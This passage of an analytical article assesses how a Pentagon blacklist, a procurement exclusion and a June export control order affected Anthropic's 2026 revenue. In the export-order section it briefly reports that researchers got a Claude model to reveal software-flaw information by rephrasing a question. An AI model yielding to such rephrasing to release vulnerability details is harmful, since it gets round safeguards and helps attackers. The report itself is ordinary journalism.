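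This method could also give a wrong estimate, too low if the engineering firms were nervous about Claude too, or too high if contractors had always been slower to adopt new software. But it would have given Lin firmer evidence than a forecast. When Anthropic resubmitted Rao's estimate in June, it had three more months of sales records it could have used for this comparison.

### What else changed Anthropic's revenue

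Mowshowitz attributed the slower third quarter mainly to model quality and competition. He said users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's terms for keeping customers' data made its Fable model less attractive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He did not name the blacklist as a cause. He is an outside commentator, but the timing supports him, because Lin's injunction was in force throughout the quarter and the D.C. Circuit did not rule for the Pentagon until five days before the quarter ended.

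Anthropic also gained customers from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of the app stores, and the company had record sign-ups in early March. If a million of those new users had started paying $20 a month, they would have brought in about $200 million by the end of December, equal to the full value of the Pentagon agreement but only a tenth of a $2 billion loss. Consumers could not have produced most of the growth, because usage-based sales, which come mainly from businesses, made up 80 percent of first-half revenue, according to Franzen. The other 20 percent, about $3.3 billion, included subscriptions from companies as well as consumers.

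For part of the year, Anthropic may have had more demand than it could meet. It said in the prospectus that it had previously sought more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reported that the strain led it to secure capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and to rent a large data center tied to Elon Musk's businesses.

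A shortage like this can hide a loss of customers or prevent a loss of revenue. Suppose Anthropic has enough computers to sell $4 billion of Claude a month, and customers want $4.5 billion. If the blacklist drives away customers who would have bought $300 million, the company can still sell $4 billion to the others. It loses revenue only once it has spare capacity. If Rao's team ignored this, its estimate was too high for any month in which Anthropic had too few computers.

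Anthropic was still able to buy more capacity, although Rao had feared that frightened investors would leave it unable to. By October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, Mowshowitz wrote, and it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. One equipment lease alone would cost about $125 billion over five years. Few companies could make commitments that large if investors and suppliers doubted they would survive. However, most of the blacklist had already been blocked when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

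Anthropic also risked losing revenue by enforcing its own usage policies, regardless of the blacklist. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating those policies, Nolan reported. At that rate, those customers would have supplied $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year. Cutting them off could have cost Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

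### The June export control order

In June the government interrupted Anthropic's sales more directly, though not as part of the blacklist. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic took both models offline for every customer on June 12. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and had taken their findings to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

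The order affected ordinary customers much more quickly than the blacklist had. A grocery chain, for example, could ignore the Section 3252 designation but could not use a model that Anthropic had switched off. But older Claude models remained available, and the shutdown affected less than three weeks of the second quarter, when revenue still grew strongly.

It also makes customers' later behavior harder to interpret. A bank that asked in July for the right to cancel its contract might have been worried about Hegseth, or about losing access to Claude again after its newest models had become unavailable overnight the month before. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic's prospectus listed both the blacklist and the export restrictions as government actions that could hurt its business, so investors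 can't tell from that list how much risk each one adds.

### What the Section 4713 exclusion cost

No court has suspended the Section 4713 exclusion, so Anthropic has lost whatever business the exclusion took away. Those losses are the closest thing to a test of Rao's lowest estimate, that the company would lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 if customers stopped using Claude for Pentagon work but kept it for everything else.

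The Pentagon reduced its use of Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to a statement that Roytburg quoted, and Hegseth boasted that it had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the public sector business, had forecast a loss of more than $150 million a year from the Pentagon. If Anthropic had lost business at a rate of exactly $150 million a year from early March, it would have lost about $86 million by the end of September. The real amount was probably lower because the Pentagon left gradually, and some of its business might have gone to other suppliers even if it had not excluded Anthropic.

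The $86 million is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months. Even a $500 million loss, which would have to include a lot of business from contractors, would be 1.5 percent. A few good days of sales elsewhere could offset the whole loss, so Anthropic's total revenue can't show whether Rao's lowest estimate was right.

The design software company Figma is one of the few contractors and software suppliers to have publicly discussed its position under the exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, which built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies, told investors on May 14 that it might find it harder to sell to the government if Anthropic remained a "supply chain risk". The danger would be greatest if the government barred Anthropic and left Figma without a suitable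 replacement. Figma's warning is evidence that Anthropic could still lose the business, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had already lost it.

Anthropic's sales kept rising through the spring and summer, while the Pentagon still officially treated Claude as a supply chain risk. Most companies outside defense evidently did not think the label alone was a reason to leave. This evidence is limited, because Lin had blocked Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, and customers might have reacted differently if they had faced that too. Her finding that the government had probably broken the law may also have reassured them.

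The exclusion remains in force. If Ramasamy's forecast was right, it costs Anthropic about $12.5 million a month, which is less than it earned in two hours at its third-quarter pace.
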